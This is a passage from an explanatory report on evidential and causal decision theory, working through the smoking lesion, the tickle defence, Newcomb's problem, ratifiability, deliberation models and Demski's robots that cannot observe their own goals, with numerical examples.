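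The report therefore has to be much better evidence of the desire than the act is. When the harm is 100, the report's odds factor must be about six times the act's: about 54 when the act's factor is 9, and about 594, or an accuracy of 99.83%, when the act's factor is 99. If the act always followed the desire, abstaining would prove that a report of the desire was wrong, and the residual evidence would be 0.7 for any report that could be wrong. An agent that acts at random needs no self-knowledge. Making an AI act more consistently on its goals would therefore raise the accuracy it needs, so its self-knowledge might have to improve as well.

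Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate the effect of a treatment. They adjust for conditions that influence both who gets the treatment and how patients fare, but their records of those conditions contain mistakes. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much error this leaves. In one of its simulations, the treatment had a true effect of 1 and went to 45% of patients with a certain condition and 90% of those without it. The records listed the condition for 90% of the patients who had it and 5% of those who did not. After adjusting for the recorded condition, two standard methods gave average estimates of 0.58 and 0.66. The error was the same with 100 patients as with 1,000, so collecting more data of the same kind would not have removed it. The paper also reports that the error grows as the treatment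 follows the true condition more closely, just as the smoker's residual evidence grows when the act follows the desire more closely.

Nab and colleagues also describe a situation in which a faulty record does no harm. A doctor is deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and researchers want to know whether the drug affects the risk of hip fracture. Use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, may affect both the doctor's decision and the risk of fracture. The doctor sees the patient's prescriptions but not what the patient buys over the counter. Because the doctor decides from this incomplete record, it is enough for the researchers to adjust for the same record. It would not be enough if the doctor could see the patient's true condition and the researchers had only a rough record of it, as may happen with frailty in studies of flu vaccination.

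If an agent's choice depends on its inner report and not directly on the desire, the act gives no evidence about the desire beyond the report. With a 70% accurate report of the desire, the chance of having the desire is 70% whether the agent smokes or abstains, so an EDT agent smokes. But if the desire drives the choice and a separate process produces the report, the report needs the accuracies in the tables. For an AI, then, it matters both how accurate its self-reports are and whether they draw on the same internal information as its choices.

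Isaacs and Levinstein propose changing the decision rule so that the agent does not need accurate reports. Their "self-confident" version of EDT uses the agent's probabilities conditional on its actual credences, utilities and available acts, even if the agent is unsure what these are. In their example, Susan is offered a Camel cigarette. She knows that she would enjoy it but not whether she prefers Camels to Marlboros. She is convinced that people with one of these preferences are more likely to have a condition that causes cancer, but she is unsure which preference she associates with it. Under ordinary EDT, she should refuse, because accepting would be evidence about her preference. Under self-confident EDT, she should smoke, and she can work this out without knowing her preference because the rule treats it as settled, whichever it is.

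Isaacs and Levinstein suggest building a robot this way if its makers cannot give it reliable self-knowledge. But such an agent would bet its life to win a nickel that its credences and utilities are what they actually are, even if it expected to lose. The rule also covers only credences, utilities and available acts, so an act could still provide evidence through something else, such as a habit that the agent's utilities do not reflect.

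### When the hidden condition also moves the act

Until now, the desire has been the only link between smoking and harm, so a perfect report of it removed all the residual evidence. Suppose instead that half of all people carry a gene that causes the harm. The harm occurs in 80% of carriers and 10% of everyone else. The desire to smoke is also more common among carriers, 80% of whom have it, compared with 20% of non-carriers. The gene also makes people a little more likely to act on the desire. Among people with the desire, 90% of carriers smoke, compared with 80% of non-carriers.

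An agent that knows for certain that it has the desire starts with odds of 4 to 1 that it carries the gene. Smoking multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.8, giving 4.5 to 1, and abstaining multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, giving 2 to 1. The chance of harm is then 0.673 if the agent smokes and 0.567 if it abstains. Smoking is worth -57.3 and abstaining -56.7, so an EDT agent with perfect knowledge of its desire abstains.

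The difference of 0.106 arises mostly because, among those with the desire, carriers abstain half as often as non-carriers. If the harm were 1,000, the agent would abstain even if 89% of non-carriers with the desire smoked, compared with 90% of carriers with it. A more accurate report of the desire cannot help in these cases. The agent would have to know whether it carries the gene, or detect the gene's direct influence on smoking separately from the desire. Sobel's popcorn signal is another direct influence of this kind.

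### When the report's errors are linked to the act

The calculations also assumed that errors in the report were unrelated to the act. A flattering bias could break this assumption. Someone who likes to think of themselves as free of cravings may fail to notice one, and the same self-image may affect whether they smoke.

Suppose 100 people have the desire and 100 do not. Smoking is less closely tied to the desire this time: 60 of the people with the desire smoke, and 40 of those without it. Everyone without the desire correctly reports lacking it. Of those with the desire, 90 report it and 10 mistakenly report that they lack it. The reports are therefore right for 190 of the 200 people, or 95%. Anyone who reports the desire has it, so their act gives them no further evidence about it. An agent that reports no desire could be one of the 10, and what evidence its act provides about the desire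 depends on how those 10 people behave.

| Self-flatterers who smoke, out of 10 | Chance of the desire if the agent smokes | Chance of the desire if it abstains | Residual evidence | EDT agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | -0.10 | smokes |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | smokes |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.048 | smokes |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 | abstains |

(As before, smoking is worth 10 whether or not the agent has the desire.)

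The errors are independent of the act only in the row with 6 smokers, where self-flatterers smoke as often as other people with the desire. If the bias also makes them careless, so that all 10 smoke, the residual evidence nearly triples and the agent abstains. If they smoke only as often as people without the desire, the errors do no harm, because people who report no desire then behave alike whether or not the report is true. If none of them smoke, abstaining becomes evidence of the desire, so an EDT agent would smoke even if it slightly disliked smoking.

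The reports are 95% accurate in every row, and 60 of the people with the desire can smoke in every row if the other 90 make up the difference. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to look at what people did when their reports were wrong, not just at how accurate the reports were and how often people smoked.

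## Learning one's own choice by deliberating

The smoker in the last section had to decide how far to trust a report about its desire. An agent without such a report might still learn about itself by deliberating, because it can notice which way it is leaning, and that is evidence about what kind of agent it is. Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, had this process in mind when he based his version of the tickle defence on the agent's final credences and desires rather than its initial ones.

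### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey turned this idea into a rule in the book's second edition (1983). An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best when the agent supposes they have finally decided on it. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's "romantic" version of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes the definition precise. Let U(B | A) be the causal value of B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if it learned that it was going to do A:

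U(B | A) = P(K | A) × u(B, K) + P(not-K | A) × u(B, not-K)

A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. U(A | A) equals the evidential value V(A). Unlike in EDT, the agent judges every alternative by the probabilities conditional on A, so the good news that B would bring doesn't count in B's favor.

In Newcomb's problem with a 95% accurate predictor, the figures are as follows.

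| Supposed decision | Chance of the million | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | 0.95 | 950,000 | 951,000 |
| both boxes | 0.05 | 50,000 | 51,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in each row, so it is the only ratifiable act. Smoking is the only ratifiable act in the smoking case for the same reason.

To apply this definition, someone first has to identify states that the agent's acts cannot influence, which takes causal judgement. Skyrms points out that anyone who has identified these states could get the right answer more simply by using CDT.

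Jeffrey had hoped to avoid causal notions. His own version separates the final decision from the act, and compares how good the news of performing each act would be, given the decision. The verdict depends on what a slip, or failure to act as decided, would indicate, so van Fraassen's prisoners, who tend to slip together, are a counterexample. If a prisoner has decided to confess, staying silent would be better news, so confessing is not ratifiable. Staying silent is ratifiable, although Jeffrey was sure that the prisoner should confess. According to Sobel, Jeffrey still defended the rule in 1981 but had changed his mind by the time he finished the second edition. Sobel adds that the rule also fails in his popcorn case, where going is ratifiable and staying is not, even though the agent is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out.

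Some problems have more than one ratifiable act. In Skyrms's example, a "nice demon" who is never wrong has predicted what the agent will do and arranged a reward for doing it. The agent gets 1 for doing Act 1 if that was predicted, 2 for doing Act 2 if that was predicted, and nothing otherwise, so both acts are ratifiable. Suppose a CDT agent starts out 90% sure that it will do Act 1 and gradually moves towards whichever act has the higher causal value. Act 1 is then worth 0.9 and Act 2 only 0.2, so the agent settles on Act 1. As *Back to ratificationism?* observes, gradual deliberation can leave the agent with a worse option than it would reach by jumping straight to the best one.

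An EDT agent gives the acts values of 1 and 2 throughout deliberation, however sure it becomes that it will do Act 1. Skyrms uses this to prove that no model of deliberation makes evidential and causal values agree in the end from every starting point. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the states given each act change smoothly during deliberation, and that nobody can trap the agent in a series of bets that is certain to lose. Skyrms concedes that a defender of EDT might rule out the starting beliefs in this example, so the theorem leaves open what happens in Newcomb's problem.

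### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Skyrms studied that question in the early 1980s, and Huttegger sets out the work in detail. Let p be the agent's current probability that it will take both boxes. Let d be the chance of the million given that it takes one box, minus the chance given that it takes both. The model makes two assumptions.

1. The *law of motion* says that p rises when taking both boxes has the higher evidential value, falls when taking one box does, and stays still when they are equal. The agent treats the current values as its best estimate of the final ones, so it grows more confident that it will choose the act that is now ahead.
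2. As p approaches 0 or 1, d shrinks smoothly to zero. An agent that is nearly certain what it will do has already taken account of most of what the act would tell it about itself.

The second assumption expresses Eells's idea of a metatickle. Without it, the agent would learn which act it was going to choose but nothing that weakened the link between the act and the box. Deliberation would then nearly always end in taking one box.

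With the usual amounts of money,

V(one box) - V(both boxes) = 1,000,000d - 1,000

so taking one box is ahead whenever d is above 0.001. To see how deliberation goes, suppose that d = 3.6p(1 - p), which makes d equal to 0.9 when the agent is evenly undecided. (Skyrms's argument does not depend on this particular formula.)

| Probability of taking both boxes (p) | d | Lead of one box over both | Direction of deliberation |
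|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | $899,000 | towards one box |
| 0.1 | 0.324 | $323,000 | towards one box |
| 0.01 | 0.036 | $34,640 | towards one box |
| 0.001 | 0.0036 | $2,596 | towards one box |
| 0.0001 | 0.00036 | -$640 | towards both boxes |

An undecided agent moves towards taking one box. As it becomes surer of this choice, it would learn less from making it. Just before it reaches certainty, the extra $1,000 starts to matter more than the remaining good news, and the agent moves back. The two effects balance when p is about 1 in 3,600, and the agent returns to this point after any small disturbance. It still has "nagging Eellsian doubts" about taking one box, as Skyrms puts it in a phrase quoted by Huttegger. It ends up taking both boxes only if it started out more than 99.97% sure of doing so.

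The balance point depends on the stakes. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the agent would settle at a 3% chance of taking both boxes, and it would end up taking both only if it started out more than 97% sure that it would.

This is a serious problem for the tickle defence because it arises even if the agent learns about itself as it deliberates. At the balance point, the two acts are rated equally under EDT, so the agent is permitted to take one box, which is impermissible under CDT. The agent has become very sure of what it will do, but its act is still evidence about the box.

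### Eells's reply and Huttegger's model

Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, replied by giving up the law of motion and keeping the second assumption. Real agents feel some urgency to act, and an agent that wants to reach a decision will avoid indecision late in deliberation. Eells argued that such an agent would end up taking both boxes.

Huttegger objects that an agent's credences and utilities do not determine whether it hurries or procrastinates. Eells's model therefore adds something to EDT, and any agreement with CDT comes from the enlarged theory rather than from EDT alone. Huttegger also doubts that being in a hurry would favour taking both boxes. The numbers above support this doubt. At the balance point, the agent rates the two acts equally and is 99.97% sure that it will take one box, so if it is in a hurry it may do what it already expects to do.

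Huttegger keeps the law of motion and changes the second assumption. In Skyrms's model, the agent stops learning about itself once the two acts have equal value, even though its act is still evidence about the box at that point. Huttegger asks why a rational agent would stop deliberating there. In the new model, d shrinks as the agent reflects, regardless of what happens to p, and once the correlation disappears, it does not return.

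Suppose d starts at 0.9 and halves with every round of reflection. For nine rounds it stays above 0.001, and the agent leans more and more towards taking one box. The tenth round brings d down to about 0.0009. Taking both boxes is now slightly better, so the agent starts to lean the other way and eventually becomes certain that it will take both. Huttegger shows that this happens from nearly any starting point and for a wide range of ways in which the correlation might fade. It happens even if the correlation never disappears, as long as d gets small enough for the $1,000 to outweigh it.

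The agent takes both boxes in two versions of Huttegger's model, but its final belief about whether the million is in the box differs between them. In the simplest version, it ends up thinking that the million is as likely to be there as not. Huttegger calls this an artefact of a simplifying assumption and gives another version in which the agent ends up certain that the box is empty.

Huttegger names two ways in which deliberation can fail to remove enough of the correlation. The agent may cycle through the same thoughts without producing new information, or it may lack integrity, so that it cannot access some of the evidence. If d levels off at 0.01, for example, the expected value of taking one box remains $9,000 higher, so an EDT agent takes one box.

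The model therefore shows what follows if reflection uncovers whatever links the agent to the box, but it assumes that reflection does this. *When to take one box, when to take two* builds the opposite assumption into its definition of Newcomb's problem. On that definition, nothing that participants notice while deliberating, including an initial inclination to take one box, should change how accurate they think the predictor is, given what they choose. An agent that can remove the correlation by deliberating is therefore not facing Newcomb's problem. But a definition cannot establish how much a particular agent would learn by deliberating.

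### Death in Damascus

Even if the correlation does fade, the agent may not end up agreeing with CDT. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* applies Huttegger's model to a problem in which neither act is better in every state. Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and is very good at predicting where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1. If she leans towards staying, she has reason to think that Death will be in Damascus and that she should flee. If she leans towards fleeing, she has reason to stay. On one account of CDT, she should settle on a probability of fleeing slightly below one half.

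Suppose the agent uses EDT. Let a be the chance that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and b the chance that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10a, and fleeing is worth 9(1 - b) - b, or 9 - 10b. Staying is therefore better if a + b is greater than 0.9, and fleeing is better if it is less.

Suppose that reflection brings a and b together by moving each of them the same distance. Their sum never changes, so whichever act looked better at the start still looks better at the end. If Tereza starts with a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, the sum is 1 and she stays. If she thinks Death is a little worse at predicting that she will flee, so that b = 0.80, the sum is 0.81 and she flees. In both cases reflection removes the correlation but doesn't change what she does. Reflection helped in Newcomb's problem because the choice there depends on the *difference* between the two conditional probabilities,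 which reflection shrinks.

Tereza could change her mind if the two probabilities move by unequal amounts. But she would reach CDT's answer only if deliberation happened to bring her to exactly the right probability of fleeing at exactly the right moment. So an agent that has eliminated a spurious correlation may still act on beliefs it formed because of that correlation.

### Certainty about one's own act

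The agent in Skyrms's model never becomes completely certain of its choice. An agent that does become certain can't compare its options, because calculating the evidential value of an act with probability zero means dividing by zero. If it knows it will take both boxes, it can't calculate the value of taking only one.

Skyrms shows that this situation requires little self-knowledge. Suppose an agent knows that it will choose the act with the highest causal value once it has finished gathering information. It also knows which act it would choose for each thing it might learn, including how it would break a tie. It must then already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. Newcomb's problem has only one such act, so the agent is certain that it will take both boxes. EDT cannot disagree with CDT here, but only because EDT assigns no value to taking one box, which the agent is certain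 it will not do.

In other problems, no agent can have this much self-knowledge. Skyrms describes a "mean demon" who makes the agent lose 50 if it does Act 1 as predicted, 100 if it does Act 2 as predicted, and nothing if the prediction was wrong. Neither act is ratifiable, so an agent that claimed to know all this about itself would contradict itself. If it does not know how it would break ties, its only consistent option is to give Act 1 a probability of two thirds and Act 2 a probability of one third, which makes the acts equally good. It then knows only that it will do one or the other.

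One could avoid dividing by zero by keeping the agent slightly unsure what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find this unsatisfactory. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had hit its circuits. If it learned that it was taking the better act, it would conclude that it was damaged and pay a large sum to be reset. Suppose the better act is worth 10, the worse one is worth 5 and the reset costs 8. The better act is then worth only 2 after the reset, so the agent takes the worse one, as it expected. Its self-knowledge is accurate partly because the agent relies on it. Van Fraassen's prisoners make the same mistake when they treat silence as a sign of a slip.

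### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong when no hidden factor is connected with its act. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of the problem. It looks for a proof of how much each choice would bring and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. If it finds no such proof, it takes the $10.

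Let S be the statement that if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. An agent that searches long enough for proofs will prove this statement, even though the second half of S looks absurd.

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
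4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, then it can prove S.

So S is provable, and the agent takes the $5. The agent has not made a logical mistake, but its statement about the $10 is true only because it never takes the $10.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that something similar can happen to an agent that uses probabilities. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements much as a betting market sets prices. Suppose one trader holds most of the money in this market and makes a conditional bet that if the agent takes the $10, the result will be bad. The agent believes the market price and takes the $5. Since the agent didn't take the $10, the bet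 is void and the trader loses nothing. The trader can make the same bet in the next round, and the agent will take the $5 again.

In both versions, the agent is wrong about an act it never performs, so experience never corrects the mistake. A perfect record of its own past choices would only make it more certain that it will take the $5.

### The chicken rule

One remedy is to stop the agent from proving what it will do. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls this "playing chicken with the universe". (UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory.) The agent first checks whether its proof system can show that it will not perform some act. If so, it performs that act immediately. Otherwise, it looks for a provable payoff for each act and chooses the act with the highest one.

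The post applies the rule to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent's own program. The proof system can prove that taking one box would bring $1,000,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking one box would bring $42. Both statements can be true only if the agent doesn't take one box, so the system could prove that the agent won't take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, and the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, no such misleading proof exists. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

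To follow the rule, the agent in the post needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No real computer can do this for every program. The agent also needs a proof system that never proves anything false. If the system ever proved that the agent would not do something terrible, the agent would do it. And if the agent cannot prove a payoff for some act, it has no way of choosing.

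An agent could also learn what it is about to do by watching itself. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a hypothetical agent that always pictures the number on its chosen bill just before taking it, so a brain scan can reveal its choice. If this agent applied the chicken rule to the scan, it would have to take the $5 after picturing a 10.

The chicken rule also works against the tickle defence. It keeps the evidential values well defined by keeping the agent from having the knowledge that would screen off its act from a predictor's forecast. An agent that cannot tell what it will do can still learn about the forecast from its own act, which is why the agent in the halting-oracle post takes one box.

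### Random exploration

A more practical remedy is to have the agent try each act at random with some small probability, often written ε. No act then has probability zero, and the agent learns from experience what each one leads to. In the five-and-ten problem, it sometimes takes the $10 by chance and gets $10. The rich trader loses money on those rounds, and the agent learns to take the $10 except when it is exploring.

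*Two Major Obstacles* points out that random acts can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. An agent that explores once in 10,000 decisions will act at random about 100 times in a million. Exploring less often makes disasters rarer but also gives the agent less to learn from.

A second difficulty is that performing an act at random may have different results from choosing it. Suppose an employer can tell whether job applicants plan to steal but can't foresee a random impulse. An applicant who steals only on such impulses may conclude that stealing does not reduce one's chances of being hired, but this would be wrong for someone who adopted stealing as a policy.

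*Two Major Obstacles* gives a version of Newcomb's problem with the same feature. The agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, so it cannot tell when the agent will explore. Whenever the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, and taking the $10 earns more. The agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time and misses the larger reward. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a prisoners' dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

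*Two Major Obstacles* treats these results as failures, but Eells would have welcomed them. Abram Demski has argued that they point to a very strong version of the tickle defence. Demski considers an EDT agent that explores and knows its own policy, so it knows what it will do apart from the random part. A predictor may know the policy too, but if it cannot foresee the random draw, the agent learns from its act only how the draw came out. The draw is unrelated to what is in the box, so the agent takes both boxes, as CDT advises. The agent also chooses a ratifiable act if there is one. If there is none, as when it has to outguess an opponent who is good at predicting it, it may choose at random with suitable probabilities.

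The argument fails if someone can predict the exploration itself. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor foresees the random draw with probability f and otherwise knows only the policy. Then, whatever the agent's policy, its chance of getting the million is higher by f if it takes one box than if it takes both. With the usual stakes, an EDT agent prefers one box if f is above 0.001.

Demski describes the exceptions as extreme cases with perfect predictors. The calculation suggests that they are more common, since a predictor who foresees only one draw in a hundred still makes one box worth $9,000 more. Computers usually produce random numbers from a "seed" by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the seed and the program can work out the numbers in advance.

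Demski also proposes that, in the remaining cases, an agent should treat an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the agent's probability of that act. The agent would then count as controlling a perfect predictor's forecast, but not an ordinary smoking lesion, because an agent that knows its own decision learns nothing more about its act from the lesion.

But suppose the lesion affects smoking by making the agent's hand slip after it has decided. Demski's rule would treat this lesion as an effect of smoking, and an EDT agent might abstain as if abstaining would prevent the lesion. This seems to be the mistake the defence was meant to remove. Demski says the proposal is far from watertight and needs a formal treatment.

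### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its act

All of these models give the agent probabilities for its own acts. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the acts it is deliberating about. If they were right, Skyrms's p would make no sense, and a deliberating agent could not calculate P(K | A) in the usual way.

*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) tries to answer two arguments for their view. The first concerns betting. Many philosophers connect a person's probability for an event with the odds at which the person would bet on it. Suppose you slightly prefer tea to coffee, and someone offers you a bet that pays $50 if you choose coffee. You might pay $40 for the bet and then choose coffee to win it. That price depends on the prize and on how much you mind drinking coffee, so it doesn't measure how likely you were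 to choose coffee before the offer.

The second argument is that these probabilities are useless, because an agent compares its acts by their values without multiplying each value by the probability that it will perform the act. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi objects that Rabinowicz overstates the view that Levi and Spohn share. They say that unconditional probabilities for an agent's options are useless in deliberation. They don't say that an agent contradicts itself by having betting rates for those options, unless one adds further assumptions.

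Joyce agrees that beliefs about one's own acts do not help to justify a choice. But he thinks that Levi relies on a mistaken way of measuring belief, and that any plausible account of free agency must allow agents to have such beliefs while they deliberate. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* also answers the arguments from betting and uselessness, and suggests many uses for the probabilities that agents assign to their own acts.

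In Newcomb's problem, for example, with a 95% accurate predictor, the chance of the million is 0.95 × P(one box) + 0.05 × P(both boxes), so an agent's probabilities for its own acts help to determine what it believes about the box. Those probabilities don't affect a CDT agent's choice in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is always $1,000 better, but they can determine its choice in Death in Damascus. They therefore have a use, although Levi could reply that the agent should get its beliefs about where Death will be from another source.

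The slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" can also mean that it is irrational, while deliberating, to take account of evidence about what you are likely to do, which is how Vavova describes it. Someone might accept this and still agree that the agent has probabilities for its acts. But this view conflicts with the tickle defence, in which the agent is supposed to learn about the hidden state by noticing which act it is leaning towards.

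People may know what they will do without any such evidence. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that we are entitled to rely on our own agency by default. Unless something shows us to be wrong, we can go straight from our reasons for an act to a decision, and in deciding we already see the future as one in which we perform the act. On this account, an agent can know that it will take both boxes simply because it has decided to. A smoker who has broken the same resolution ten times has lost that entitlement and needs to consider those failures when predicting whether they will keep it.

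Outside observers may also be limited in what they can predict. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about it and even if it does not choose at random. For example, if someone proves to an agent following the chicken rule that it will take a certain action, it takes a different one, so a forecaster who shares the forecast will be wrong. A forecaster who keeps the forecast secret, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does, avoids this and may know what the agent will do when the agent cannot.

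## Agents that cannot observe their own goals

The deliberating agents in the last section know what they want and are unsure only about what they will do. An AI could act on goals without knowing what they are. Fallenstein assumed that an AI would know its utility function, but Abram Demski's post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes robots that don't know theirs.

### The robots and the hunter

Each robot has an epistemic module, which holds its beliefs, and a decision module, which combines those beliefs with the utility function to calculate how good each act is. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function, the robot's source code or the workings of the decision module. The robot therefore uses its goals in every decision but can learn what they are only from its actions. This rules out the tickle defence, because the robot never notices anything like a craving.

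Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10. The other half value it at -1 because cigarettes cost money. All of them value being destroyed at -100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they have never seen the list, so they can't tell which type they are.

The traditional case is flawed because EDT agents would produce no correlation to worry about. Demski designed this case to avoid that flaw. All the robots follow the same decision theory, and any correlation comes from their own choices.

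Suppose the robots use EDT but also explore, smoking at random 1% of the time. Robots that don't love smoking smoke only when they explore. If smoke-lovers did the same, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at 10 - 50 = -40 and abstaining at -50, so it would start to smoke. But if smoke-lovers always smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of being on the list, and they would stop. They settle at a smoking rate between 1% and 100%, where smoking and abstaining look equally good.

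Let smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the others. The chance that a smoker is on the list is then k/(k + 1), while for an abstainer it stays very close to one half. The two acts are equally good to a smoke-lover when

10 - 100 × k/(k + 1) = -50

which gives k = 1.5. In a population of 100,000, about 750 smoke-lovers and 500 other robots smoke.

| Robot | Chance of destruction if it smokes | Chance if it abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
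|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT smoke-lover | 0.6 | 0.5 | -50 | -50 |
| EDT, other type | 0.6 | 0.5 | -61 | -50 |
| CDT smoke-lover | 0.5 | 0.5 | -40 | -50 |
| CDT, other type | 0.5 | 0.5 | -51 | -50 |

CDT smoke-lovers always smoke. EDT smoke-lovers abstain about 98.5% of the time, although the hunter destroys them whether or not they smoke. They smoke just often enough that a robot's probability of destruction is 0.1 higher if it smokes than if it abstains. That difference equals the benefit of smoking divided by the harm of destruction, so to an EDT robot the expected harm of smoking cancels the benefit.

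The result depends on how common smoke-lovers are. A reader derived the general formulas in the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* and checked them with a simulation. The formulas give the following rates when exploration is very rare.

| Share of smoke-lovers | How often an EDT smoke-lover smokes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 times the exploration rate |
| 50% | 1.5 times the exploration rate |
| 80% | 2.25 times the exploration rate |
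| 95% | 53% of the time |
| 99% | 91% of the time |

The change comes at 90% because, above that, a robot already thinks it is so likely to be on the list that smoking can't raise the probability by another 0.1. Smoke-lovers then have to smoke often before abstaining looks equally good.

Demski also asks whether the robots would do better if they chose a policy as soon as they were switched on, before learning anything. This "updateless" approach helps EDT in some other problems, but it changes nothing here because knowing even less would not help the robots.

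### Is ignorance an excuse?

Demski concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent, but doesn't think it is unrealistic as an extrapolation of current AI systems, and considers it a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their values. One could reply that the robots' ignorance is to blame and that EDT chooses as well as it can given what they know. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, attributes this defence to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argues that any decision procedure can make a choice that looks bad if the agent lacks a critical fact. Carlsmith is unconvinced, because refusing to smoke seems like a mistake that an agent should be able to avoid even if it is unsure about its own psychology.

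The table supports Carlsmith here, since the CDT robots are just as ignorant and still smoke. It is less clear that this makes EDT irrational. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) cites Demski's post as an example of judging decision theories by whether they give the intuitively right answer. It argues that such an intuition is not a reason, and that we should ask whether the reason behind it (here, that choosing isn't about managing the news) is convincing in itself. Whether or not EDT is irrational, the EDT robots are unsafe in this report's narrow sense, because they give up 10 units for good news about a list they can't change.

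The robots also have to be ignorant in a particular way. Another commenter tried to construct a counterexample to EDT without such an odd design. An agent must decide whether to attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and -1,000 if it fails. It thinks success is 50% likely, but it can run a calculation that will move this to either 1% or 99% and reduce its payoff by 10. Under CDT, the agent should run the calculation, which has an expected value of 34.5. The commenter argued that an EDT agent that always ran the calculation would take its own attempt as a sign that the calculation had come out well, so it would skip the calculation and attempt the mission.

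The answer in the thread was that an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it hasn't run the calculation, so attempting the mission is not evidence of good odds. The commenter accepted this and came to see the example as showing how badly designed an agent must be for EDT and CDT to recommend different actions. Demski's robots are that badly designed, because their choices depend on something their beliefs cannot reflect.

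### A counter-case against CDT

Demski had been attracted to a general argument for CDT. In this argument, EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on everything that feeds into its decision. Real agents can't do this, so CDT corrects the resulting error by ignoring the correlations that full self-knowledge would have screened off.

Johannes Treutlein replied in the comments with a case in which ignoring them leads to a worse outcome. This time the robots do not mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure but later makes it so ill that it loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that will be destroyed and -90 to one that will survive. The other robots hate smoking, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

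The hunter will destroy every smoke-lover, so every smoke-lover would gain by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover puts its chance of being destroyed at one half, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-90) = -40, and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly on the list. It therefore values smoking at about 10, and smokes.

Treutlein's argument needs a further assumption if the robots explore. Smoking is worth more than 0 to an EDT smoke-lover only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers, so smoke-lovers must already smoke more than nine times as often as the others. If both types start out smoking only when they explore, EDT smoke-lovers will abstain too.

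Someone else in the thread defended CDT by retelling the case with a magic sword that helps good people do heroic deeds and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. Nobody knows for sure whether they are good or evil. A good person who thinks they are probably evil seems right to leave the sword alone. A human might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and conclude that they are good, but that feeling would be extra information that the robots do not have.

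This is a fair defence of CDT as a theory of what to do when you don't know your own goals. It also shows that CDT doesn't prevent every problem that ignorance causes. CDT keeps the robots from giving something up just to get good news, which is enough for safety in the narrow sense, but it also makes them ignore something that their decision module is using.

### One robot's beliefs and another's desires

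Treutlein attributed the problem in both cases to an inconsistency in the calculation. A smoke-loving robot's epistemic module assigns some probability to the robot being the other type, but its decision module uses a smoke-lover's preferences to evaluate every outcome, including those in which the robot is not a smoke-lover. The robot fails, in Treutlein's words, to "condition two factors of the same product on the same knowledge".

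One way to remove the inconsistency is to make the robot uncertain in both places. It would then value smoking as a smoke-lover would if it is one, and as the other type would if it is not. For Demski's robots, smoking comes to 0.5 × (-90) + 0.5 × (-1) = -45.5 and abstaining to 0.5 × (-100) + 0.5 × 0 = -50. Both types now make the same calculation and smoke, so smoking is not evidence of a robot's type and no spurious correlation arises. But the robots no longer act on their own goals. Half of them buy cigarettes they don't want, and in Treutlein's case no robot smokes, although every smoke-lover would be better off smoking.

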